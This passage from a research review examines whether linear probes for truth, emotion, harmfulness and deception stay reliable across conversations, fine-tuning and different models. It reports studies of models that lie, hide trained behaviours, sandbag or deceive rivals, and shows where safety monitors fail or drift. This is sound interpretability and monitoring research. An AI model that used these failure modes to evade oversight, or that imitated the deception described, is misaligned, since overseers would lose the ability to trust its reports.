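| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

After the chakras conversation, Gemma answered every question about chakras incorrectly, and on balance the probe scored the wrong answers as more factual than the correct ones. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to catch false statements by checking whether the model internally represents them as false.

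The correct answers to questions about a model's consciousness are open to dispute. Lampinen and colleagues added the chakras conversation partly because its questions have clearer answers.

### What moves the scores

Other models had produced the conversations, but this made little difference. When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's side as closely as possible, the margin changed in a similar way.

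In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. A single exchange could also undo part of a long shift. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a user message revealing that the model was being evaluated and asking for a review of its answers, then a reply criticising those answers. The margin on chakra questions moved a long way back towards the true answers but did not become positive. The margin on generic questions unexpectedly shrank, although Gemma still answered about 95% of them correctly.

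Stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues tested one about a civilisation inside the sun, which barely changed the margin, and one about a language model named Gemma that becomes conscious, which changed it somewhat more. Strange claims in the text are therefore not enough to reverse the scores. It seems to matter that the model presents the claims as its own, although two stories are a small sample.

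The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion version, perhaps because the smallest model is worse at using a long context. Qwen3 14B could not be used to check the results from the longer conversations because it answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation.

The reversals also occurred with contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels and looks for a direction that gives consistent signals on yes/no questions. Lampinen and colleagues kept the 70 of 100 runs whose directions could identify at least 90% of true answers to generic questions. After the conversations, these directions often did worse than chance on the relevant questions and on many generic ones.

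The researchers also steered Gemma just before it answered, using a direction they had fitted at that position to predict whether the answer was "Yes". Adding the direction made "Yes" more likely without a conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but it made "No" more likely after the chakras conversation. Adding the same direction can have opposite effects even if its meaning stays the same, as in the network that multiplied its two numbers to decide whether to recommend a film. Even so, anyone who steers a model halfway through a conversation cannot count on the effect seen at the start.

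### Three explanations of a reversed score

A reversed score has at least three possible explanations. The direction may now represent something other than truth. It may still represent truth, with the model now representing false answers as true. Or the researchers may have mislabeled the direction from the start, because it tracks something that usually accompanies truth, such as what the model's current role would assert.

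The results on the generic questions are evidence against a change of meaning. At the end of the chakras conversation, the direction still separated true from false answers about basic science. If it had come to stand for falsehood, or for something unrelated to truth, the scores for those answers should have changed too. The direction might now mean one thing for chakras and another for physics, but this explanation would need a rule that predicts its meaning on other topics.

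One weakness in this argument is that the generic questions were also easier. Without a conversation, Gemma answered 99% of them correctly, compared with 78% of those about chakras. Perhaps any long, odd conversation would disrupt scores on questions that Gemma answers less reliably. Asking the consciousness questions after the chakras conversation would be a fairer test. The conversation's relevance to the questions may still matter, since Gemma's accuracy on the identity questions fell much further after the conversation in which the model calls itself a god.

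Stable results on generic questions are weak evidence that a probe is reliable enough for monitoring. An engineer who tested the probe with physics questions in the middle of the chakras conversation would find that it worked, even though it was failing on questions about chakras.

The model may have changed its assessment of the answers, in which case the probe detects that assessment accurately even though the assessment is wrong. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) shows that a direction labelled "correct" can follow a model's own judgement. Lu had four models answer mathematics problems and questions about film actors, eight times each, and then asked each model whether a given answer was correct. The informative cases were the correct answers that a model rejected and the wrong answers that it endorsed.

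Lu found a direction in one subject by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, then used it to score answers in the other subject. In all eight comparisons, wrong answers that the model endorsed tended to score higher than correct answers that it rejected. Lu recorded the activations before asking for the model's judgement, so asking could not have caused the result. The experiment covered only questions that a model answered correctly some of the time, and only high-confidence judgements, so such conflicts between judgement and correctness may be rare in ordinary use.

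If Gemma's "factual" direction also follows the model's judgement, the reversed scores mean that Gemma had come to judge the chakra claims true. Any such change was probably not lasting, because the scores swung with every change of side in the argument about consciousness, and one request for a review partly reversed them.

The remaining possibility is that the direction was given the wrong name. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this in a game where the right labels are known. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials cannot distinguish them. Jayabahu calls this problem "perfect aliasing".

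Jayabahu scored each probe by the chance that it rated a random trial with a true bit of 1 above one with a true bit of 0. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed probe gives 0. In a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned from rewards to deceive every rival, probes trained on ally trials averaged 0.006 on rival trials at the last layer. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. Anyone who trusted the label on the ally-trained probes would have wrongly concluded that the model no longer represented the truth, or hid it.

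The better probes had twice as many training examples, including labelled ones with rivals, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement. The bit also appeared explicitly in the prompt, so the probe may have detected a leftover copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, and a probe trained on both kinds of trial still recovered it in the later layers. However, none of the models tested deceived rivals reliably.

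Like Jayabahu's rival trials, Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day examples separate the true answer from the expected one, but they don't separate it from what the character being played believes. Someone playing opposite day knows the real answer and says the reverse, whereas a mystic who believes in chakras states sincere beliefs and is usually right about whether sound travels in a vacuum. In both the ordinary and the opposite-day examples, the truth matches what the character believes, so even the retrained probe could have learned to detect either.

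A direction for "true according to the current role" would explain most of the results: the stable generic questions, the reversals on the topic of conversation, the swings in the argument and the weak effect of stories. The direction's meaning would have stayed the same, and only the researchers' label would be wrong, just as "black" was the wrong label for what the Othello network tracked, which was "mine".

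Another experiment casts doubt on this as a general account. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. They compared false statements that a character would have believed, such as "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. The prompts worked to the extent that the model always identified itself as the character.

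A truth probe trained without any role barely tracked the characters' views. For all 15 characters, prompting raised the probe's scores for falsehoods the character would have believed relative to those the character would have rejected, but not enough to place them among the true statements. A direction that separated the two kinds of falsehood was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). This model evidently represented what a character would believe separately from what is true.

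Several differences could explain why the two experiments disagree. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly took activations at the end of a statement in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues took them at the model's own answer. That is probably not the whole explanation, because moving the statements to the model's side did not significantly change the results. The experiments also used different models and roles. A prompt to play Darwin makes the pretence explicit, as a story does, whereas the chakras conversation draws the model into its role turn by turn. It may also be harder to change how a model represents the facts of modern physics than how it represents claims about its own consciousness.

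Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation, rather than a change in what the model "believes". They point to the swings between the two sides of the argument and to the similar results for replayed and live conversations. But role-play could mean either that the direction tracks the role's view, or that it tracks truth and the model temporarily moves its answers along it to suit the role. To test which is right, researchers could train a probe on conversations in which characters are wrong about known facts, then test it on other characters who are wrong about different facts. If the probe still distinguished true statements from false ones, the model would still be representing the truth in a way the original probe missed.

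The evidence so far covers only a few concepts and a handful of conversations, because each conversation needed its own set of questions. Lampinen and colleagues note that asking a question may change the role the model is playing. They measured factuality from activations after the answer, so they could not easily test whether those activations affect what the model says. They also have not found the mechanism behind the reversals.

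### Does the truth direction turn?

Context could also rotate a direction without changing what it stands for. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured rotation in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They prompted each model to support or refute a statement, subtracted the activation for the false response from the one for the true response, and called the result a truth vector. They then repeated this with a relevant passage in the prompt and measured the angle between the two vectors.

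In the early layers the vectors were almost at right angles. The angle between them shrank in the middle layers, where probes for truth usually work best, but never reached zero. In the later layers the angle levelled off or grew again. It was larger when passages contradicted what the model had learned in training than when they agreed with it.

A general truth direction may turn less than these angles suggest, because each vector comes from a single statement and includes features specific to that statement and passage. A probe that uses only what the two vectors share would be unaffected by their differences.

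Jayabahu found a similar problem with probes that are retrained for every condition. Across 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals, newly trained probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which made it look as if some wordings reversed the model's representation of truth. A single unchanged probe scored at least 0.875 on all 14 versions. For one version, both probes scored perfectly on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged probe scored 0.986. Most of the apparent change therefore came from the probes. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem by using one probe for the whole conversation.

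### Emotions of the moment

In the argument about consciousness, the "factual" scores depended on who was speaking. The emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave similarly. Evidence from Sofroniew and colleagues suggests that these directions follow only the emotion that matters at the current point in the text, rather than a character's lasting mood.

Researchers wrote messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one a helpful assistant would show, such as messages from a user who is nervous about AI. Probe scores at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation (0.11) with scores at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply. The scores at the colon predicted the emotional tone of the reply well (correlation 0.87).

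Earlier text can still change how strongly a concept scores. In one test, a user wrote that a marriage was going either well or badly, then described the same anniversary party in the same words. In the later layers, "happy" scored higher during the party description if the marriage was going well. The direction was the same in both versions, and the activations moved along it in a way that fits its label.

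Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a direction that always registers a speaker's mood, even when the mood is irrelevant to the current sentence. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters express an emotion, hide it, or talk about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the passages it scored highest in ordinary documents had little discernible emotional content, so it had apparently learned peculiarities of the dialogues.

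The model's attention modules can retrieve information from earlier words when it becomes relevant, so the model may not need to represent a lasting state, such as a mood, in every activation. The state could instead be spread over the text, and a probe that reads one activation at a time would miss it.

Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, almost at right angles to it, for the other speaker's. Neither set was specific to the user or the assistant. When the turn passes from a frightened user to a calm assistant, the score for the current speaker's fear drops, although the user is as frightened as before. A researcher who had labelled that direction "the user is afraid" would wrongly conclude that it had stopped working or changed its meaning.

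### New places for familiar words

In the examples so far, the directions came from training, and the conversation changed only the scores along them. A text can also give words an arrangement that the model has never seen. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a square grid. They generated a long list of words by repeatedly stepping from one word to a random neighbour, and gave Llama 3.1 8B the list but not the grid. Lubana and colleagues' invented map of nine words is the same type of test.

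To see how the model arranged the words, Park and colleagues averaged the activations for each word over the last 50 words of the list. They plotted the averages along their principal components, the directions in which the averages vary most. With enough text, the plot took on the shape of the grid. In a similar test with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as expected of two fruits. Twenty layers later they were on opposite sides, as on the ring.

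A measure called Dirichlet energy shows how well the activations fit the arrangement:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose three words are in a row, apple–car–bird, and each activation is a single number. If the average activations are 0, 5 and 1, the squared distances between neighbours are 25 and 16. The sum counts each pair twice, so the energy is 82. If they are 0, 1 and 2, the energy is 4.

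The energy fell as the list grew longer. Shortly after the energy reached its lowest point, the model quickly got better at naming a valid neighbour as the next word. Copying a neighbour from earlier in the list could not explain this improvement, because copying works as soon as a word has appeared once, while the model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then quickly.

This is strong evidence that a word's pattern as a whole changes with context. But the plots show only the directions with the most variation. The information that "apple" is a fruit could still be present in a direction that now accounts for less of the variation.

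An experiment with the days of the week suggests that old content does survive. Language models already arrange the days in a circle, and Park and colleagues put them on a ring in a scrambled order. With enough text, the model's predictions followed the new order. The first two principal components still showed the ordinary week, while the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. Because the old arrangement remained alongside the new one, a probe for the ordinary order could probably have kept working.

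### Habits that carry over

Conversations can also keep a model behaving as it already does. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied whether models that refuse a request, flatter a user or state a falsehood tend to do so again in the next turn. They tested three open models on conversations built from questions on similar topics.

To measure persistence, they added the probability that a behaviour continues after a turn where it occurred and the probability that it stays absent after a turn where it did not. The sum is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference. On one set of harmful requests, models refused 90% of the time after refusing and complied 67% of the time after complying, which gives 1.57. For false statements, the sum was only about 1.13.

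Simhi and colleagues then compared the average activation at the start of answers with and without each behaviour. The angle between the two averages was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals and 6 to 14 degrees for false statements. Across models and behaviours, a behaviour tended to persist more when the angle was larger (rank correlation 0.78). They call this a "geometric trap", in which the distance between the two states makes it hard for the model to leave the one it is in.

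Similarity between consecutive questions could explain part of this persistence more simply. A model may refuse two harmful requests in a row because both are harmful. Simhi and colleagues checked this in Llama 3.1 8B by keeping the question the same and varying what happened in the previous turn. The sums for refusals were 1.17 and 1.05, compared with averages of 1.57 and 1.59 across the three models in the main experiment. The previous turn still had an effect, but apparently a much smaller one.

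They also found that when a model switched behaviour, its activation covered on average only 77% of the angle between the two states, possibly because the previous turn still had some effect. Borderline questions could also explain this, because a model is more likely to switch on them and their activations may lie between the averages for the two states whatever happened in the previous turn.

When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the topics, the tendency for one refusal to make another more likely mostly disappeared, but the angles between refusing and complying in the model's activations stayed about the same.

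## Does a probe survive further training, new data or a different network?

A language model's weights stay the same during a conversation, but developers regularly fine-tune, compress or replace their models. People also use models on kinds of text that a probe's training examples never covered. If a probe stops working after such a change, the network's pattern for the concept may have changed. Or the pattern may be unchanged, and the probe may have relied on something that happened to accompany the concept in its training examples.

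### Telling a moved pattern from a poor probe

The easiest check is to train a new probe in the new setting. If the new probe also fails, the information may be gone, or a weighted sum may no longer recover it. If the new probe succeeds, the information is there, but the result doesn't show which explanation of the old probe's failure is right. For example, the film-review probe relied on length, so retraining it on reviews of every length would have fixed it even though the network had not changed.

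Researchers can also compare the old direction with the new one. If the network has changed, they need to compute both from the same examples, because different examples can give different directions even in an unchanged network. A change in direction doesn't always harm the old probe. Suppose fine-tuning moves positive reviews from (2, 1) to (2, 2) and negative ones from (−2, 1) to (−2, 0). The difference between them rotates by about 27 degrees, from (4, 0) to (4, 2), but the old weights (1, 0) still give scores of 2 and −2.

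Steering both networks with both directions is a stronger check. If each direction has the expected effect in its own network but not in the other, the pattern has probably moved. If the old direction had no effect even in the old network, its label was doubtful from the start.

When only the data change, researchers can look for a single direction that separates the examples in both settings. If that direction also separates examples they didn't use to find it, the two settings share a pattern that the old probe missed.

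### How concept directions form

Training can keep acting on a concept's directions long after a probe's accuracy has levelled off. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 properties of words, such as part of speech, through 19 saved versions of two small models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They trained new probes on each version and measured how sensitive the model's next-word predictions were to the directions those probes used:

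π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

Here g is the gradient, which lists how fast the prediction loss changes with each number in an activation, and U contains the concept's k directions. Random directions would capture a share of k/d in a space of d dimensions, so the researchers divided π by k/d and took the base-2 logarithm. If the film-review network had a single gradient of (3, 1), the horizontal direction's share would be 9/10 and a random direction's share would be 1/2. Their ratio is 1.8, and its logarithm is about 0.85. The researchers then subtracted the same quantity for probes trained on random tags, like those of Hewitt and Liang, and called the result Concept Energy.

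For 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one, Concept Energy first peaked before the probes' selectivity rose fastest. In the larger model, Concept Energy for most grammatical and semantic properties peaked between training steps 64 and 1,000 of 143,000, then declined. It rose again later for word frequency, and for some properties it peaked several times while the probes' accuracy climbed steadily.

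Wang and colleagues show that the accuracy of newly trained probes can stay steady while a network's predictions come to depend more or less on a concept. Their results don't show how long an early probe would have kept working, because they fitted new probes each time. High Concept Energy doesn't show this either, since it means that predictions depend on a direction, not that the direction is turning.

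Truth becomes easier to decode over much of training. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the error of newly trained truth probes fell from 0.286 at 10,000 steps into OLMo-3 7B's training to 0.111 in the released base model. Post-training the base model to follow instructions lowered the error further.

### Old probes on fine-tuned models

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1. The probes' training prompts included pairs with the same alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person.

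Tsatsos measured the probes by their AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The direction from harmless to harmful prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from other collections, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

Directions for 38 unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", turned by similar amounts in the reasoning models. The fine-tuning had evidently turned much of the activation space, not just the direction for harm. By Tsatsos's calculation, turns of this size should have left the old probes with 82% to 86% of the separation that new probes achieved. The old probes kept 88% to 98%, perhaps because part of the turn was toward directions that had no weight in the probes, as in the example with reviews at (2, 2) and (−2, 0).

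*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found many more failures. The study trained probes for four properties on two small chat models, froze the probes, and then compressed the models or fine-tuned them with small sets of added weights. Compression lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Across all updates, probes for personal information failed by this standard in 57% of tests, and probes for harmfulness in 36%. Probes that separated safe from unsafe requests in XSTest, the collection Tsatsos trained on, failed in only 8%, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to.

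New probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases Duan checked. Duan also repaired old probes without labels, by running the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. With this map, the old probes worked again in all 111 cases that needed repair, by a lenient standard that required only regaining half the lost AUC or reaching 0.70. But the probes for personal information, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, from 0.855 before fine-tuning. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse.

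This is good evidence that the patterns had moved and the information had survived. It doesn't show that the probes were named correctly, because such a map restores whatever a probe measured before, even if that only correlated with the named concept.

A probe can also keep ranking prompts correctly while its threshold stops working. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the models. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled or fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUC, which measures ranking, never changed by more than 0.0058.

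A uniform shift in the scores can do this. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new average, and the probe flags 15% of harmless prompts. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same and the direction still separates the two groups, but a given score no longer means what it did. Shire and Kim brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of their first phase by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts.

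Most of the change in a concept's direction may happen early in post-training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared directions for a model's recognition that it is being tested. The cosine between the directions in the base and post-trained versions of OLMo was 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the 32-billion one. The cosine between successive post-trained versions was at least 0.998. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found a similar jump with refitted probes for a different kind of information. Their accuracy on OLMo 2 7B rose from 0.787 to 0.953 in the first stage of post-training and then levelled off.

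*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the pattern for truth stayed nearly the same. The two versions had similar truth directions. When applied to the chat model, the base model's truth probe scored within four percentage points of the chat model's own probe on all six test sets. Adding or subtracting the base model's truth direction also changed the chat model's "true" and "false" answers about as effectively as using its own.

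The refusal direction, however, transferred poorly from the base model to the chat model. Adding the chat model's own refusal direction made it refuse all the harmless requests in the test, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. In the base model, that direction had raised refusals from 1% to 59%. Each direction worked in its own model, and the cosine between them was very low, which suggests that the pattern for refusal had changed.

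The label may be part of the problem, though. Du and colleagues computed both directions by subtracting activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. The chat model refused 98% of the harmful requests and the base model only 21%, so the base model's direction may have reflected harm more than refusal.

### Learned features after fine-tuning

A sparse autoencoder can make the effects of fine-tuning look much larger than a direct comparison of activations does. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and encoded the activations from before and after with an autoencoder trained on the original model. The average cosine similarity between old and new activations stayed at 0.96 or higher in the layers tested, but the similarity between the autoencoder's codes for them fell to 0.557 in a late layer after fine-tuning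 on logical inference.

The cosine between codes can overstate a change, because an autoencoder can switch features when an activation barely moves. The cosine between activations can understate one, because, as Tsatsos notes, a few coordinates with very large values can dominate it. Finding out whether a feature's meaning has changed requires examining the texts that activate it before and after fine-tuning, or testing its effect in both models.

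How well an old dictionary works depends on the model and the training. Tsatsos cites a 2024 experiment in which an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's predictive performance by a standard measure, compared with 99.01% for an autoencoder trained on the chat version. For an early Gemma model, the base model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics mainly affected a small subset of features.

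In a more extreme case, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of the image model CLIP removed about 80% of the features found in the original model. The old dictionary's reconstructions had larger errors than guessing the average activation every time, so its labels would have described the new network badly.

### Truth and deception in new data

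New data can make a network seem to have changed when its weights are the same. In 2021, Bolukbasi and co-workers found that the texts that most strongly activated a unit in the language model BERT could share one theme in one collection of texts and a different theme in another. The unit seemed to stand for a different thing in each collection because each showed only part of what activates it.

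Probes for truth had a similar problem. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on true and false statements. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the probes misclassified even negated versions of their training statements. Adding "not" to a true statement makes it false, so a probe for truth should have changed its classification. These probes must have relied partly on something other than truth.

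Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and co-workers, November 2025) is a harder test for deception probes. It contains lies and honest answers from four open models in seven settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tests several kinds of probe on four of those settings. The table gives the AUC for probes two thirds of the way through the layers of Mistral Small 3.1. The follow-up probes use the activation after the question "Was your last response deceptive?"

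| Setting | Ordinary linear probe | Follow-up probe | Follow-up probe trained in the same setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a falsehood about itself | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Choosing wrong answers to dangerous questions | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it has dangerous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The activations clearly differed between lies and honest answers in every setting, but probes trained in other settings often missed the difference or reversed it. An AUC of 0.13 means the probe scored the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie in 87% of pairs. In that setting, the honest answer admits to dangerous knowledge and the lie denies it, so a probe that responds partly to dangerous content could produce this result even if the pattern for deception had not changed.

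The new probes may rely on correlates too, since lies and honest answers within one setting can differ in wording or subject.

Natarajan and colleagues tested how much better training examples would improve deception probes. They trained probes on factual statements that followed a prompt to be either honest or deceptive, then tested them on ten collections of deceptive answers from Gemma 2 9B. A probe trained with generic prompts had an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. The average rose to 0.797 when the researchers picked the best probe for each collection from a set that covered specific kinds of deception, such as lying under pressure, but they used the test results to pick it. Probes trained on examples from the same collection they were tested on reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

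The gap between 0.797 and 0.993 could mean that different kinds of deception have different patterns. It could also mean that the general probes gave too much weight to correlates. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a way to separate these explanations. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other collections:

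- **Reports about insider trading:** AUC of 0.706
- **Answers to a question about the insider trading:** 0.874
- **Sandbagging**, or deliberately doing badly on a task: 0.606

They then found the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most. Probes restricted to these directions and trained on each target collection reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.95, so the directions contained the information the probes needed. They then used labelled examples from each target to select directions one at a time, but still trained the probe's weights only on the role-playing scenarios. With 8 to 15 directions, the AUC rose to about 0.93 on the insider-trading reports and 0.83 on sandbagging.

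The film-review probe could be repaired in a similar way, by retraining it on the same reviews while ignoring the second number, which encoded length. It would then work on short reviews too. Yoo and Skapars's results likewise suggest that much of the original probe's failure came from how it weighted its directions. Some patterns that separated deception from honesty in role-play also did so in the other settings.

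Selecting directions this way requires labels from the new setting, which an engineer may not have. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the role-playing examples at both ends of each direction and judge whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. Keeping the 19 highest-rated directions raised the AUC to 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars did not intervene on the directions, so the probed model may not use them when it deceives.

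In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute separated the effect of a new kind of lie from the effect of training a model to tell it. They trained 13 models to hide various behaviours. Some models, for example, assumed that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers trained new detectors for every model, so outdated detector weights could not explain a failure. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers. Guessing gives 0.5.

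A standard deception probe scored 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested but only 0.52 on the trained models' lies. A follow-up probe, which used the model's answer to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Cooney and colleagues then used a prompt instead of training to produce the gender secret. The standard probe still scored close to chance, so the kind of lie was enough to make it fail. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the trained models.

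The labels in such tests can also be wrong. A model that has learned to repeat a falsehood, and holds no contrary belief, isn't lying in the sense these researchers use, so a good probe should not flag it. Cooney and colleagues found that an earlier model, trained to believe that the user was female, still assumed a male user 23% of the time. A probe's failure on that model would be weak evidence about the pattern for lying.

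Some probes stay accurate on new data. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe trained to predict DeepSeek-R1's answers on one multiple-choice test was 67.8% accurate on a harder one, where guessing would give 25%. Training the probe further on 19 questions from the harder test made almost no difference, although that may be too few to improve a probe much.

### Separately trained networks

The fine-tuned models in these experiments started from the weights of the models the probes were trained on. Two networks with different random starting weights have no such link, and may represent positive reviews along different axes. Often a probe trained on one network can't even be applied to the other, because their activations differ in size. Activations in Tsatsos's smallest Qwen model have 3,584 numbers, while those in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096.

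MacDiarmid and co-workers detected sleeper agents using directions that worked across models with different hidden goals but the same base model. According to Tsatsos, the directions did not transfer between base models. The base models may still have represented the trigger in related ways, because a difference in coordinates would be enough to prevent transfer.

A fairer test aligns the networks first. Researchers run the same texts through both and fit a matrix M that turns the second network's activations, h₂, into approximations of the first network's, h₁. They then apply the first network's probe, with weights w, to the result:

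w · (Mh₂) = (Mᵀw) · h₂

For the horizontal and vertical film-review networks, M swaps the two numbers, so the probe weights (1, 0) become (0, 1). This gives the right probe for the second network without anyone having to label its activations.

A steering direction needs a different conversion. If v₁ steers the first network, the matching direction v₂ in the second must satisfy Mv₂ = v₁. The two conversions agree when M only rotates or swaps axes, but generally differ when it also stretches the space.

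Like a linear probe, a linear map between two networks can fit a small set of examples perfectly, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers therefore have to test the map on new texts, and mismatched pairs, like those in Duan's control, give a useful baseline. If an old probe works on the second network through a properly tested map, that network contains the information that the probe measured in the first.

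Another approach, which doesn't require fitting a map, is to describe each activation by its similarity to the same network's activations for a fixed set of anchor examples. This description is called a relative representation. Suppose the anchors are one very positive and one very negative review. Swapping the two numbers in every activation changes the coordinates of the review being probed and of both anchors, but not the angles between them, so a probe trained on these similarities would still work.

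*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests this idea on fine-tuned models. In Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary probes lost about 8 to 10 percentage points of AUC after fine-tuning, while anchored probes lost less than 5 on average. So, in the ways that affected the probes, fine-tuning changed the similarities between examples less than it changed the coordinates. These models all come from the same original model, so this is only indirect evidence about separately trained ones.

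Features learned by sparse autoencoders are harder to compare between networks because the autoencoders themselves introduce differences. Two autoencoders trained on the same network from different random starts can find different features, an instability that Barez and colleagues list among the method's known failures. A feature missing from a second network's dictionary may therefore still have a counterpart in the network itself.

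The procedure for training a probe transfers to other networks more easily than the probe's weights do. Cooney and colleagues trained new detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. For lies requested by a prompt, the detectors tended to be more accurate in more capable models. Probes can therefore detect this kind of lying in many separately trained networks, but the direction they use could differ in each one.

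## Can something stay fixed while the patterns change?

The main reply to the dynamical theorists is that even when a concept's pattern changes, the concept still corresponds to something more abstract that stays the same. This might be the distances between patterns, the path an activation takes, or the function a pattern has in the rest of the system.

### Readouts that move with the code

In the film-review network, positive reviews are at (2, 1) and negative ones at (−2, 1). Suppose further training rotates the activations by 90 degrees, so that every (x, y) becomes (−y, x). Positive reviews are now at (−1, 2) and negative ones at (−1, −2). The old probe, with weights (1, 0), now gives −1 for both. A probe with weights (0, 1) gives 2 and −2, the same scores the old probe gave before the rotation, and the two kinds of review are still 4 apart.

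The new weights are the old ones turned by the same 90 degrees. This works for any rotation R, because

(Rw) · (Rh) = w · h

If a later layer's weights rotate with the activations, its output stays the same. Training encourages this because it adjusts all the layers together to reduce a shared error. It does not update an experimenter's probe, so the probe's weights do not change.

The most direct way to update a readout is to compare activations for the same review before and after the rotation. With two numbers per activation, one review is enough, because only a 90-degree rotation takes (2, 1) to (−1, 2). With 1,024 numbers, determining an arbitrary rotation takes 1,023 independent activations. Duan repaired old probes using paired activations like these, without labels.

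Without such pairs, the readout needs other information to identify the positive group. The distance of 4 between the two groups doesn't help, since it is the same whichever one is positive. A single labelled review would be enough, and so would unequal distances among more than two groups. Suppose mixed reviews form a third group, 3 away from the positive reviews and 2 away from the negative ones. The positive group is then the only one with distances of 4 and 3 to the others, so a readout could identify it after any rotation.

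An engineer can realign a decoder when activity patterns change, but even if that decoder works, later regions of the brain may not have realigned. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, cites a 2018 experiment in which only part of the information that researchers could decode from brain activity was statistically related to behaviour.

### Shared geometry

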